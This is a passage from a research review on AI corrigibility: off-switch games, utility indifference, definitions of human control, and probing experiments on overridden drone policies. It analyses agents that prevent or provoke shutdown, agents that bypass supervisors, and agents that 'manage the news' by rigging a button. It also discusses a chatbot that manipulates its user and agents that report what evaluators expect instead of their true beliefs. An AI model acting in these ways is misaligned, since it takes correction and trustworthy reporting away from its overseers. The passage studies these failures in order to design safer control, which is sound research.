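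They also warn that experiments that alter an internal representation and look for matching changes in behaviour can be circular. In their view, requiring the changes to match assumes that the agent adapts well to interventions, and therefore that it has a causal model. The warning does not apply if the experimenter treats the match as an open question.

Asking the agent is not a reliable shortcut. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the same framework and define an agent as a map from interventions to policies. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an agent that reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answer its evaluators would judge true. If a robot's trainers check its answers against the override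 log, it may learn to predict the log's contents. It would then answer wrongly about any override missing from the log, even if its network had registered the event.

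## When an agent has reason to accept an override

The learners described so far treat an override as a cost, treat it as part of the environment, or ignore it. An agent could instead treat an override as the decision of someone who knows more than it does. If the agent also shares that person's goals, it has a reason not to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game between a robot and a human.

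### The Off-Switch Game

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's objective is to get the human the best outcome it can. It moves first and has three options. It can act without asking, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

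A rational human lets the robot proceed exactly when U is not negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] ).

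The first term is the benefit the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without waiting. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly the best option.

At the crossing, U is 10 if the road is safe and −50 if it is dangerous. If the probability of danger is 0.2 and the supervisor is perfect, deferring is worth 0.8 · 10 = 8, stopping is worth 0, and going alone is worth −2. Deferring is still best when the robot is confident that the road is safe. If the probability of danger is 0.02, going alone is worth 8.8 and deferring is worth 9.8.

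Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focused mainly on uncertainty about human preferences, since people can't write down exactly what they want. They add that even a robot that knew those preferences could choose disastrously if it lacked some fact that the human had. The proof covers both cases because it requires only that the human knows the sign of U and acts on it.

The argument for deferring fails if the robot treats the human as an ordinary part of the environment. If the human approves with a fixed probability p, whatever U is, waiting is worth p · E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so it never exceeds the larger of those two values. With a 0.02 probability of danger and a supervisor who approves half of all proposals at random, deferring is worth 4.4 and going alone is worth 8.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch that operates at random like this to lightning. To have a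 reason to defer, the robot must represent how the chance of an override depends on the value of the proposed action, and a world model in which "go" fails half of the time doesn't contain that information.

However, deferring does not prove that a robot has such a representation. A robot that had tried both waiting and bypassing the supervisor many times, with U as its reward, would average 8 for waiting and −2 for bypassing, and would learn to wait without any model of a human. The robot in the game has no such history, so it has to work out these values from what it believes about the human.

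The robot also has to be unsure of U to have a reason to accept an override. In an ordinary MDP, an agent can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave the same way, because it can't learn more about the reward by acting. When there is an off switch, a human pressing it gives the robot evidence about U. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from that evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for the human's decision is then optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

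### Supervisors who make mistakes

Let d be the probability of danger, and suppose that the supervisor stops a fraction q of dangerous crossings and a fraction f of safe ones. Deferring is better than going alone by the harm that the supervisor prevents minus the benefit that the false alarms cost:

50 · d · q − 10 · (1 − d) · f.

With d = 0.02 and q = 1, deferring is worth 9.8(1 − f), which is less than the 8.8 from going alone once f exceeds about 0.10. If the supervisor catches only half of the dangers, this threshold for f drops to about 0.05. With d = 0.2, deferring can be the best choice even when supervision is much worse. If the supervisor catches half of the dangers and stops an eighth of the safe crossings, deferring is still worth 2, compared with 0 for stopping and −2 for going alone.

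The belief update from the prize-and-frog example gives the same limit. If the robot puts the probability of danger at p after a stop, going is worth 10 − 60p, which is negative only when p is above 1/6. With d = 0.02, q = 1 and f = 0.102, p is almost exactly 1/6. The robot should therefore prefer deferring to going alone if a stop would put its estimate of p above 1/6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a human who errs less often when more is at stake. The human approves with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β near 0 means almost perfect choice and a large β means almost random choice. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

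Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply approval rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices track U, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of the second term being larger is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the information to choose the right action and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

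A designer could strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian belief. They also calculated that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. For instance, a robot programmed to put the probability of danger at 0.2 when it is really 0.02 would defer to a supervisor who stops half of all safe crossings. It would earn 4.9 on average, compared with 8.8 if it acted alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between a robot that has too little incentive to be switched off and one that asks too often to be useful.

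### Wrong models of the human

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argues against blind obedience as a long-term aim, though it accepts that a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow. It compares robots that follow every order with robots that use orders as evidence of the human's preferences and then do what seems best. A robot that infers preferences can always do better than an obedient one if its model of those preferences is perfect.

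A robot obeys less than it should if its model of the human lacks features the human cares about, and obeys more if the model includes extra, irrelevant ones. Suppose the crossing robot's model of its supervisor includes speed and battery life but not safety. No combination of preferences about speed and battery life explains an order to stop at the kerb, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. The paper proposes checking for missing features by looking at how the robot responds to its first order. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best fit the orders it has received should nearly always obey the first one. If it is inclined to disobey, its model probably lacks something, and it should become more obedient.

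A wrong prior causes a similar problem. The Off-Switch Game is a form of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) cite *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) for the result that an agent with an inaccurate prior may ignore instructions, so that instructions can no longer correct its important errors.

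Suppose the true probability of danger at the crossing is 0.2, but the robot estimates it at 0.001. The robot then values going alone at 9.94. If it also believes that the supervisor stops 1% of safe crossings by mistake, it values deferring at 9.89, so it bypasses the supervisor and earns −2 on average instead of 7.92. This happens even though the supervisor is excellent by ordinary standards and the robot's only error is its prior.

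Such mismatches are probably normal. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) observe that people's preferences relate to their behaviour in much more complex ways than any common model assumes, including the noisy choice rule above. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred preferences become wrong, so a misspecified model can still be useful.

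### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but still assumes that the human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal.

In their main example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

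| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well.

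The assistant therefore bypasses a rational human, who benefits as a result. This is a problem for anyone who wants guaranteed deference, but the assistant isn't working against its supervisor.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to the human's, and that never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing limited communication can, counterintuitively, make the assistant defer less often. An assistant that can report everything it has observed can leave the decision to the human. Otherwise, it has to represent what the human doesn't know, as well as how the human's decisions depend on what they do know.

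### Whether deference can be guaranteed

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 · 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer misleads Rob with probability ε, whether or not she likes the hotel, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

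Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to receiving free information, which never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off. Neth objects that deferring also binds the robot to the answer. Listening to Alice would do no harm if Rob could still choose freely afterward, but with ε at 2%, Rob would then book the hotel whatever she said. The same can happen with the crossing robot. If the false-alarm rate is 0.2, a stop raises the probability of danger only from 0.02 to about 0.09, so a robot that learned from the stop but was free to disregard it would cross.

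Neth also doubts that artificial agents will always want information. An agent may sometimes prefer not to learn if its decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or allows imprecise probabilities. Even an agent that maximises expected utility may refuse free information if it suspects that it will update its beliefs incorrectly. This suspicion would be reasonable, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.

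One reply is that a robot shouldn't defer to a signal it has good reason to distrust, which Neth accepts if the robot has a reasonable prior. But the game was supposed to provide safety without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that robots might rarely fail to defer. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want.

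His argument refutes the guarantee but doesn't establish how often a sensible robot would refuse to defer, which depends heavily on the stakes. If an accident at the crossing caused a loss of 200 instead of 50, a robot that put the danger at 0.02 would tolerate false alarms at up to 41% of safe crossings. Rob's limit of 1.2% is so low partly because Alice would lose at most 10 from a bad booking.

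### Agents that don't mind an override

A different approach makes the agent indifferent to overrides, so it doesn't matter whether the agent trusts the supervisor. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. Unlike an ordinary AI, an indifferent one would have no reason to take control of the detonator or the person.

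Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't achieve this. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that the agent will give up reward to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to get it pressed if that reward is too high. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) finds such a threshold in a simulated world, where a "child" agent can serve the requests of a supervising "mother" or switch her off. In the training world, the child prefers to switch her off when the reward for serving a request falls below about 0.82 times the reward from its own activity. A fixed reward would therefore stop working if the child found something more rewarding to do.

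Soares and colleagues study a compensation that adjusts itself. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility and U_S a utility that favours shutting down. The agent takes an action a, learns whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its overall utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the button,
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first part of f gives the agent what it could have expected without the press, and the second removes whatever it expects to gain from shutting down, so its expected utility is the same with or without a press. The agent shuts down after a press because f(a) is already fixed and only U_S is left to maximise. Before a press, it won't sacrifice any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

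This approach has two known failures. In one, an agent that builds heavy machinery has no reason to put resources into making the machines shut down when the button is pressed. If they keep running, U_S is lower, but f(a) is higher by the same amount.

The other failure comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

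An informed supervisor can have the same effect as the arm. Suppose the crossing robot can also propose to dash across a motorway, which is safe one time in a hundred and then earns 11. A perfect supervisor stops the other 99 attempts. When no override occurs, the dash is worth 11 and the ordinary crossing 10, so the indifferent robot proposes the dash and, because it is usually stopped, spends almost all its time at the kerb.

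Causal indifference, a later variant that Carey and Everitt analyse, replaces conditioning with causal interventions. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

This agent considers both possible instructions but assumes that its actions can't influence which one it receives. It therefore prepares to obey a shutdown instruction and avoids building machines that won't obey one. It also has no reason to choose actions for the evidence they would provide, since do(no press) carries no information about the coin. For the same reason, it ignores what the supervisor knows about the road. The table shows how each design values a proposal to go when danger is at 0.2 and the supervisor raises no false alarms.

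| Design | Supervisor catches half of the dangers | Supervisor catches all dangers | What the agent must represent about the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to an informed supervisor | 3 | 8 | How its probability depends on the value of the proposal |
| Utility indifference | 3.33 | 10 | What to expect when it doesn't happen, and what shutting down is worth when it does |
| Causal indifference | −2 | −2 | What follows from each instruction, but not why or how often the supervisor gives it |

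These values match the earlier ones from averaging rewards by proposed action, averaging them by executed action, and crossing with no supervisor. The causally indifferent robot stays at the kerb and earns 0, although proposing "go" would have been worth 8 with a perfect supervisor.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies compensatory rewards to an agent whose reward function changes partway through. In one example, a robot hands out age wristbands at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. A compensatory reward at the change of jobs removes the benefit of doing so, and the robot goes back to judging people's ages. The method is fragile because an agent that deleted the compensatory reward from its own reward function would lose nothing in expectation.

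They also prove that if an agent can't influence an event and receives a constant reward whenever the event happens, it behaves exactly as if it believed the event impossible. Its beliefs can still be accurate, so a probe might find a good prediction of an override in a network that acts as if an override were impossible.

These failures are hard to avoid by choosing a cleverer utility function. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the agent the goal of being shut down, so that it switches itself off if it escapes human control. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might do harm to make people press the button.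 *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it appears.

### Definitions of human control

An agent can obey every stop and still be outside human control. A robot might distract its supervisor so that stops rarely come, or ask for permission only once it is in the middle of the road, where stopping is worse than going on. Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together exclude such cases:

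- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down with probability 1 under do(shutdown request).
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

The distracting robot violates vigilance, and the one in the road violates caution. An agent that satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution is "shutdown instructable", and Carey and Everitt prove that its expected utility for the human is never negative. Obedience is defined with do(), so it covers even requests that the human would never make. Therefore, one can't conclude from a log of past overrides that an agent is obedient in this sense, even if it complied every time.

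Carey and Everitt contrast this with shutdown alignment, which requires the agent to shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really values and does the opposite of what the user said. The chatbot shuts down at the right times, but if the user came to value being obeyed for its own sake, it would keep disobeying and do worse than if it had shut down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to the agent never being worse than shutdown under changes of this kind, provided the changes don't make the human less vigilant.

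None of the earlier designs meets the full definition without strong assumptions. Utility indifference can produce an agent that obeys the requests it receives, but only if the human happens to remain vigilant and the agent happens to remain able to shut down under indifference. Causal indifference needs weaker assumptions and can achieve full obedience, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. A CIRL agent shuts down at the right times if it knows the human's values and observations, can control its own shutdown, and never receives unnecessary requests.

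Carey and Everitt therefore propose making the three conditions explicit constraints on whatever else the agent optimises. Such an agent would need to represent what counts as shutting down, whether its supervisor can give the right instruction, and what would be lost by stopping. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. They instead suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate the agent's plans in front of the human, or penalising actions whose effects are large or hard to reverse.

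## Experiments on the internal states of trained agents

Only experiments on trained agents can show whether a network represents overrides. The most direct evidence comes from a drone study by Conrad and colleagues, who overrode a trained policy in flight and examined its memory after returning control to it. Most other experiments look for representations of something related, such as what another agent is about to do, or whether a variable reached its value by itself or was set by somebody.

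### A drone regains control

The simulated drone flies at a constant 1.5 metres per second over a square area 20 metres wide. It decides only how sharply to turn, ten times a second. It must reach its destination without hitting any of ten other aircraft, which wander around the area at a third of its speed. Its information is deliberately limited. It receives tracks of at most the three nearest aircraft, and these tracks update only every two to six steps and sometimes go blank. The destination is visible for five steps and then hidden for the next 40, so the drone has to remember where it is going.

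The policy is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network that carries a second list of numbers, the cell state, to retain information for longer. By the later part of training, half of the flights included an override, during which one of four scripted supervisors took control for 5 to 20 steps. The failures described below therefore occurred even though the network had been trained with overrides.

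Conrad and colleagues gave both flights in each matched pair the same starting conditions and random seed. They counted a post-handback collision when only the overridden flight collided after handback, and a lost success when only the overridden flight failed. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback, because a supervisor who hands back an aircraft that is about to crash is to blame for the crash.

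### What happens to the memory

The study's probes score 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. In undisturbed flights, they scored 0.91 for the drone's next action, 0.80 to 0.86 for its position, and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. The memory also held information about the past, but less about earlier steps. For position and nearest distance, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.84 for ten steps earlier and 0.55 to 0.64 for 30 steps earlier.

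After an override, the probes recovered less information, especially about the next action and past quantities. The loss was smaller for current quantities, probably because each new observation helps to rebuild them, whereas observations after handback do not restore a past position that the drone's internal state no longer encodes.

A lower score could also mean that the memory holds the same information in a different format that the old probe can't decode. Conrad and colleagues therefore estimated the error due to the change in format and subtracted it. They also fitted separate probes to the overridden flights. The corrected losses were still mostly positive.

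Flights that lost more readable information tended to go worse. Lost successes made up 39% of the quarter of flights with the smallest loss and 54% of the quarter with the largest. The association remained after controlling for how far the override had moved and turned the drone and how close the nearest aircraft was at handback. The loss may still not have caused the worse flying, because an override that ends in a crowded corner could both disturb the memory and make the rest of the flight harder in ways these measurements miss.

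Transplanting memory from overridden flights into undisturbed ones provides better evidence, and it raised the post-handback collision rate by 4.6%. If that figure is in percentage points, it is a bit under a third of the standard network's rate of 0.15 in the main comparison, although the two experiments used different sets of overrides. This suggests that the memory causes some of the collisions, and the rest presumably result from where the override leaves the drone.

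In one test, the two networks received identical observations after handback, and the disturbance faded as expected as their memories converged. In real flights they converged much more slowly. Conrad and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which a slightly wrong memory makes the drone turn slightly differently, which changes its next observations, and those observations keep the memory different.

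### Longer overrides and worse supervisors

One long override did more damage than several short ones.

| Overrides in the flight | Steps overridden in total | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |

Three ten-step overrides were no worse than two, so the length of the longest unbroken override appears to matter more than the total number of overridden steps. This may be because the memory fills with the results of someone else's flying during an override and can recover while the drone flies itself between overrides.

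Lost successes also depended on how the supervisor behaved. With the hostile supervisor, they rose from 25% for a ten-step override to 30% for a twenty-step one. They rose from 18–20% to 23% with a supervisor that flew straight on, as a drone does when its radio link drops, and with one that steered by simple rules from the drone's own observations. The planner that knew every aircraft's true position did the least harm at both durations, but even its overrides made some flights fail that would otherwise have succeeded. These percentages are only comparable within one experiment, since lost successes from a single twenty-step override reached at most 30% here and 48% in the table.

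Wiping the drone's memory when it regained control after an override made collisions more frequent, because this also removed information the drone still needed about its destination and the traffic. Freezing or hiding the drone's observations during the override didn't reliably help either.

### Telling the network that its action was replaced

Conrad and colleagues then built three networks that receive the override flag and the drone's previous proposal. Each network first processes this override information separately from the ordinary observations, and the designs differ in where the two meet:

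- The dual-feature network joins the two streams and feeds them into one shared memory.
- The dual-memory network gives each stream a memory of its own and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The gated network uses the override information to scale and shift each feature of the observations before it enters memory. It could learn, for example, to give less weight to the drone's turn rate while somebody else is steering.

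All three learned the ordinary navigation task at least about as well as the standard network, and they coped much better with overrides.

| Test | Measure | Standard network | Three new designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overrides | Post-handback collisions | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Scheduled overrides | Lost successes | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Supervisor more likely to step in as an aircraft gets closer | Lost successes | about 0.47 | 0.24–0.38 |
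| Human operator | Lost successes | about 0.65 | 0.21–0.25 |

The dual-memory network was the weakest of the three alternatives to the standard network. When a supervisor always stepped in once another aircraft came within 2 metres, the dual-memory network lost about 47% of its successes, which was little better than the standard network. The dual-feature network lost about 24% and the gated network 29%. The dual-memory network receives the override information too late to affect how its memory of the traffic forms, and Conrad and colleagues think this may be why it does worse.

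The human result is the most striking but also the least secure. Each network had forty overridden flights, so a rate of 0.65 means 26 lost flights, compared with eight to ten for the new designs. That gap is too wide to attribute to chance. But a single operator flew all of them and chose when to take over, for how long and where to steer, so the four networks were not tested under the same overrides. The study also used few training seeds, and retraining the same network from a different seed can produce a noticeably different policy. I trust the overall improvement more than the ranking of the three designs.

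It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the flag alone, because the new networks differ from the standard one in the flag, the previous proposal and the separate processing. Conrad and colleagues trained another baseline with matching capacity and input processing, but they report their headline reductions (74% fewer collisions and 69% fewer lost successes for the best design) relative to the standard network.

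### Whether the memory records the override

The study shows that overrides damage a memory, but not that the memory records them, because the probes did not test for the override itself.

The standard network could in principle detect that it had been overridden. Its hidden state contains a good prediction of its next action, and the following observation includes the resulting turn rate. Comparing the two would reveal that someone else had chosen a hard turn towards the nearest aircraft. A supervisor that flies straight would be harder to detect, because the network often flies straight itself. But the large improvement in the new designs suggests that the standard network either never made the comparison or gained little from it.

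The new designs receive the flag as an input, so a useful test would be to give the trained network a false flag at handback and see whether it turns differently. If it does, the flag affects its behaviour, and if it doesn't, the improvement must come from the other changes.

### What agents encode about other agents

Researchers have done more work on what agents encode about each other, and a network that models other agents would have some of the parts it needs to model a supervisor. In an early study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks between them. A linear probe on one agent's first hidden layer predicted which landmark another agent would end up at with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A linear probe on the raw observations was less accurate, so the network had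 made the information easier to read.

Matiisen and colleagues describe this as rudimentary intention reading, which seems too strong. Each agent observed the others' positions but not their velocities, and it had no memory of earlier positions, so it couldn't have inferred anyone's goal from their movements. The probe beat chance even at the first step, before any agent had moved. It probably detected something closer to a judgement about the layout, such as which landmark each agent is nearest to.

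A second experiment suggests that this knowledge was shallow. In ordinary training the agents had divided up the landmarks, and in successful episodes one of them went to the third landmark 99% of the time. Matiisen and colleagues paired that agent with two new partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. The group covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the partners left the third landmark free, but in only 5% and 2% when they left one of the others free. Shuffling the agents' positions in each other's observations during training largely solved the problem. A network trained under one supervisor might likewise learn that supervisor's habits rather than how to respond to what a supervisor does.

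Later studies suggest that networks don't always learn to represent information about others, even when it would be useful. *SkyNet* (2026) probed game-playing networks for the total value of an opponent's face-down cards. A linear probe could recover nothing from the basic network. It did better than guessing the average only on a version with additional prediction tasks, set from the player's own point of view, where it explained about 17% of the variance. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network directly on labels for what a partner in a cooking game intends to do, such as fetching an onion. Models with much broader training may need less of this targeted training. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that linear probes could read what a character in a video believes from many attention heads of a multimodal language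 model.

*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) probes agents for signs that they are about to need an old memory. It claims only that probes can predict this need, because a probe can't show that a network uses what it encodes.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, edited the internal representations of driving policies. They borrowed the approach from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which had read an agent's planned moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from its recurrent memory. They first trained probes to predict where surrounding vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They then added the direction that stood for "this vehicle will be there" to the network's representation of one vehicle, and checked whether the car's planned route changed. It changed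 in 37 of 58 cases for the policy trained by reinforcement learning, 36 of 59 for a policy trained by imitation, and 40 of 64 for a larger trajectory-prediction model.

This is good evidence that one part of the network responds to what another part encodes about other vehicles. But the planned route was the output of a probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the car would have driven differently. The experiment corrected a wrong prediction in only five of the 58 cases and introduced an imaginary conflict in the rest.

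The networks also made poor use of information about other vehicles. In the runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last ten steps, or one second, which was too late to avoid the collision. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, the policies left the road more often. Apparently they depended on the presence of traffic as well as on its behavior.

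The same editing technique could be applied to the drone if a probe found a direction in its activations that separates steps where its action was overridden from steps where it was not. The probing studies described here test for representations of plans, positions, cards and beliefs, but not of who chose the agent's last action.

### Measuring an agent's effect on others

Some designers build a causal question about other agents into the training. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for influencing what others do. Agent k asks how agent j would have acted if k had done something else. With aₖ for the action k took and ãₖ for an alternative, the influence is

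c = KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ãₖ, s) · p(ãₖ | s) ]

where the sum runs over all of k's possible actions. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is 0 when they are the same. The first distribution is what j does given k's actual action, and the second is what j does on average over everything k might have done.

In two games where agents gain by cooperating but are tempted not to, this reward raised the group's total score. In one game, the influential agent learned to move only when chasing an apple, so a partner that saw it move could infer that an apple was outside the partner's field of view. In the first experiment, the training program computed the influence directly from the other agents' policies. In a later one, each agent learned a model of what the others would do and used it to simulate the alternatives.

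At the crossing, the same formula gives different values for a supervisor who reacts to the robot and one who doesn't. Suppose the robot proposes "go" and "creep" equally often, and the supervisor overrides half of the "go" proposals and none of the others. The influence is about 0.14 for "go" and 0.29 for "creep". If the supervisor instead tosses a coin whatever the robot proposes, the influence is 0 for both. A learned model of this kind would contain some of the information a robot needs to tell a responsive supervisor from a random one. But rewarding the robot for influence over its supervisor would be a bad idea, because it could earn that reward by provoking or dodging overrides. Jaques and colleagues note that influence need not be cooperative.

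### Separating one's own effects from other changes

An agent that could tell which changes it had caused could detect an override without a flag. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trains a network to infer, from two successive images of a game, which action the agent took between them. Only the part of the image that the agent controls provides useful evidence, so the network learns to attend to that part without anyone labelling it.

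The method wasn't designed for overrides, but it could detect them simply by comparing the action inferred from the images with the action the robot proposed. During an override, the inferred action would be "stop" while the proposed action was "go". This works only if the network was trained on executed actions. If the training log recorded proposed actions, the network would have been trained on images of a stationary robot with the label "go".

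*From Prediction to Self* (2026) puts a number on the same idea. It compares two models that predict the next observation, one that knows the agent's action and one that doesn't, and defines agency gain as the difference in their squared errors:

gain = error without the action − error with the action.

Suppose that "go" moves the robot forward by 1, "stop" leaves it in place, and the robot proposes each command half the time. A model given the proposal predicts the movement exactly. A model without it does best by always predicting 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25, so the gain from including the proposal is 0.25. If a supervisor then holds the robot still, the first model is wrong by 1 after every "go". Its mean squared error rises to 0.5 while the second model's stays at 0.25, so the gain drops to −0.25.

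A jammed motor would produce the same drop, so a robot could at best learn from either method that its proposal didn't take effect, not that someone else made a choice.

### Variables that somebody set

The distinction between seeing a stop and setting one also has an experimental counterpart. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on thousands of small puzzles, each with a new causal graph of five variables, one of them hidden. The network had four steps to gather information. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and identified it in the network's input, and the network picked a variable and received its value as reward. The network received no explicit instruction about causality, and its weights stayed fixed during testing, so whatever it learned about a new graph had to be in its hidden state.

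Suppose a hidden variable A raises B and lowers C by the same amount. If B happens to be −5, then A is probably about −2.5, given the noise in these puzzles, and C about 2.5. But if the environment has set B to −5, B's value gives no information about A, and C is 0 on average. A network that confused the two cases would overestimate C in the second case and pick it.

Some of the networks gathered only observational data. When such a network queried a variable, it received data from cases where that variable happened to be 5, rather than cases where it had been set to 5. In the final step, these networks still chose as if the variable had been cut off from its usual causes. In a test graph that Dasgupta and colleagues work through, the trained network chose according to the correct values, whereas a purely statistical reasoner with full knowledge of the correlations used the wrong ones.

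So ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network that treats set and observed variables differently. But the setting was easy in two respects. The network always received a signal that named the variable, much like the source flag in the drone study. And in the final step the value always came from outside, so the network never had to distinguish a set value from an observed one, which it would have to do for an override without a flag.

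### Markers from the study of animals

Psychologists have tested animals for the same distinction. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light brings both a noise and food. When the rats later heard the noise alone, they searched for food. They searched less when they had produced the noise themselves by pressing a lever. As in the puzzle of A, B and C, a noise that the rat made is no evidence that the light came on.

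*Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) argues that standard learning agents have hardly any notion of an intervention. It uses the philosopher James Woodward's distinction between three ways of learning about causes. An egocentric learner learns only from the results of its own actions, while an agent-centric learner also learns by reproducing what other agents do. An intervention-centric learner understands that anything external can intervene. If a falling broom hits a switch and a light comes on, this learner knows that it can also turn on the light by pressing the switch. Woodward thinks that only humans fully have this ability. In Lansdell's view, reinforcement learning resembles egocentric learning and imitation learning resembles agent-centric learning, and neither requires any idea of an intervention.

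Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, use a less demanding standard, counting any model as causal if it keeps actions and interventions distinct from observations. The networks that solved the causal puzzles would meet this standard. Lange and Kording add that model-free reinforcement learning can produce adaptive behaviour without an explicit internal model, so competent behaviour under overrides wouldn't prove that an agent has one.

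Lansdell proposes behavioural markers for the more demanding standard and tested two of them in small experiments. In one, a network was shown three flashing lights. The first light triggers the second. The third is triggered either by the second or, after a longer delay, by the first. A passive observer can't tell which, because the pattern looks the same either way. An observer can tell if something outside the system sets off the second light by itself, because the third then follows only if the second causes it.

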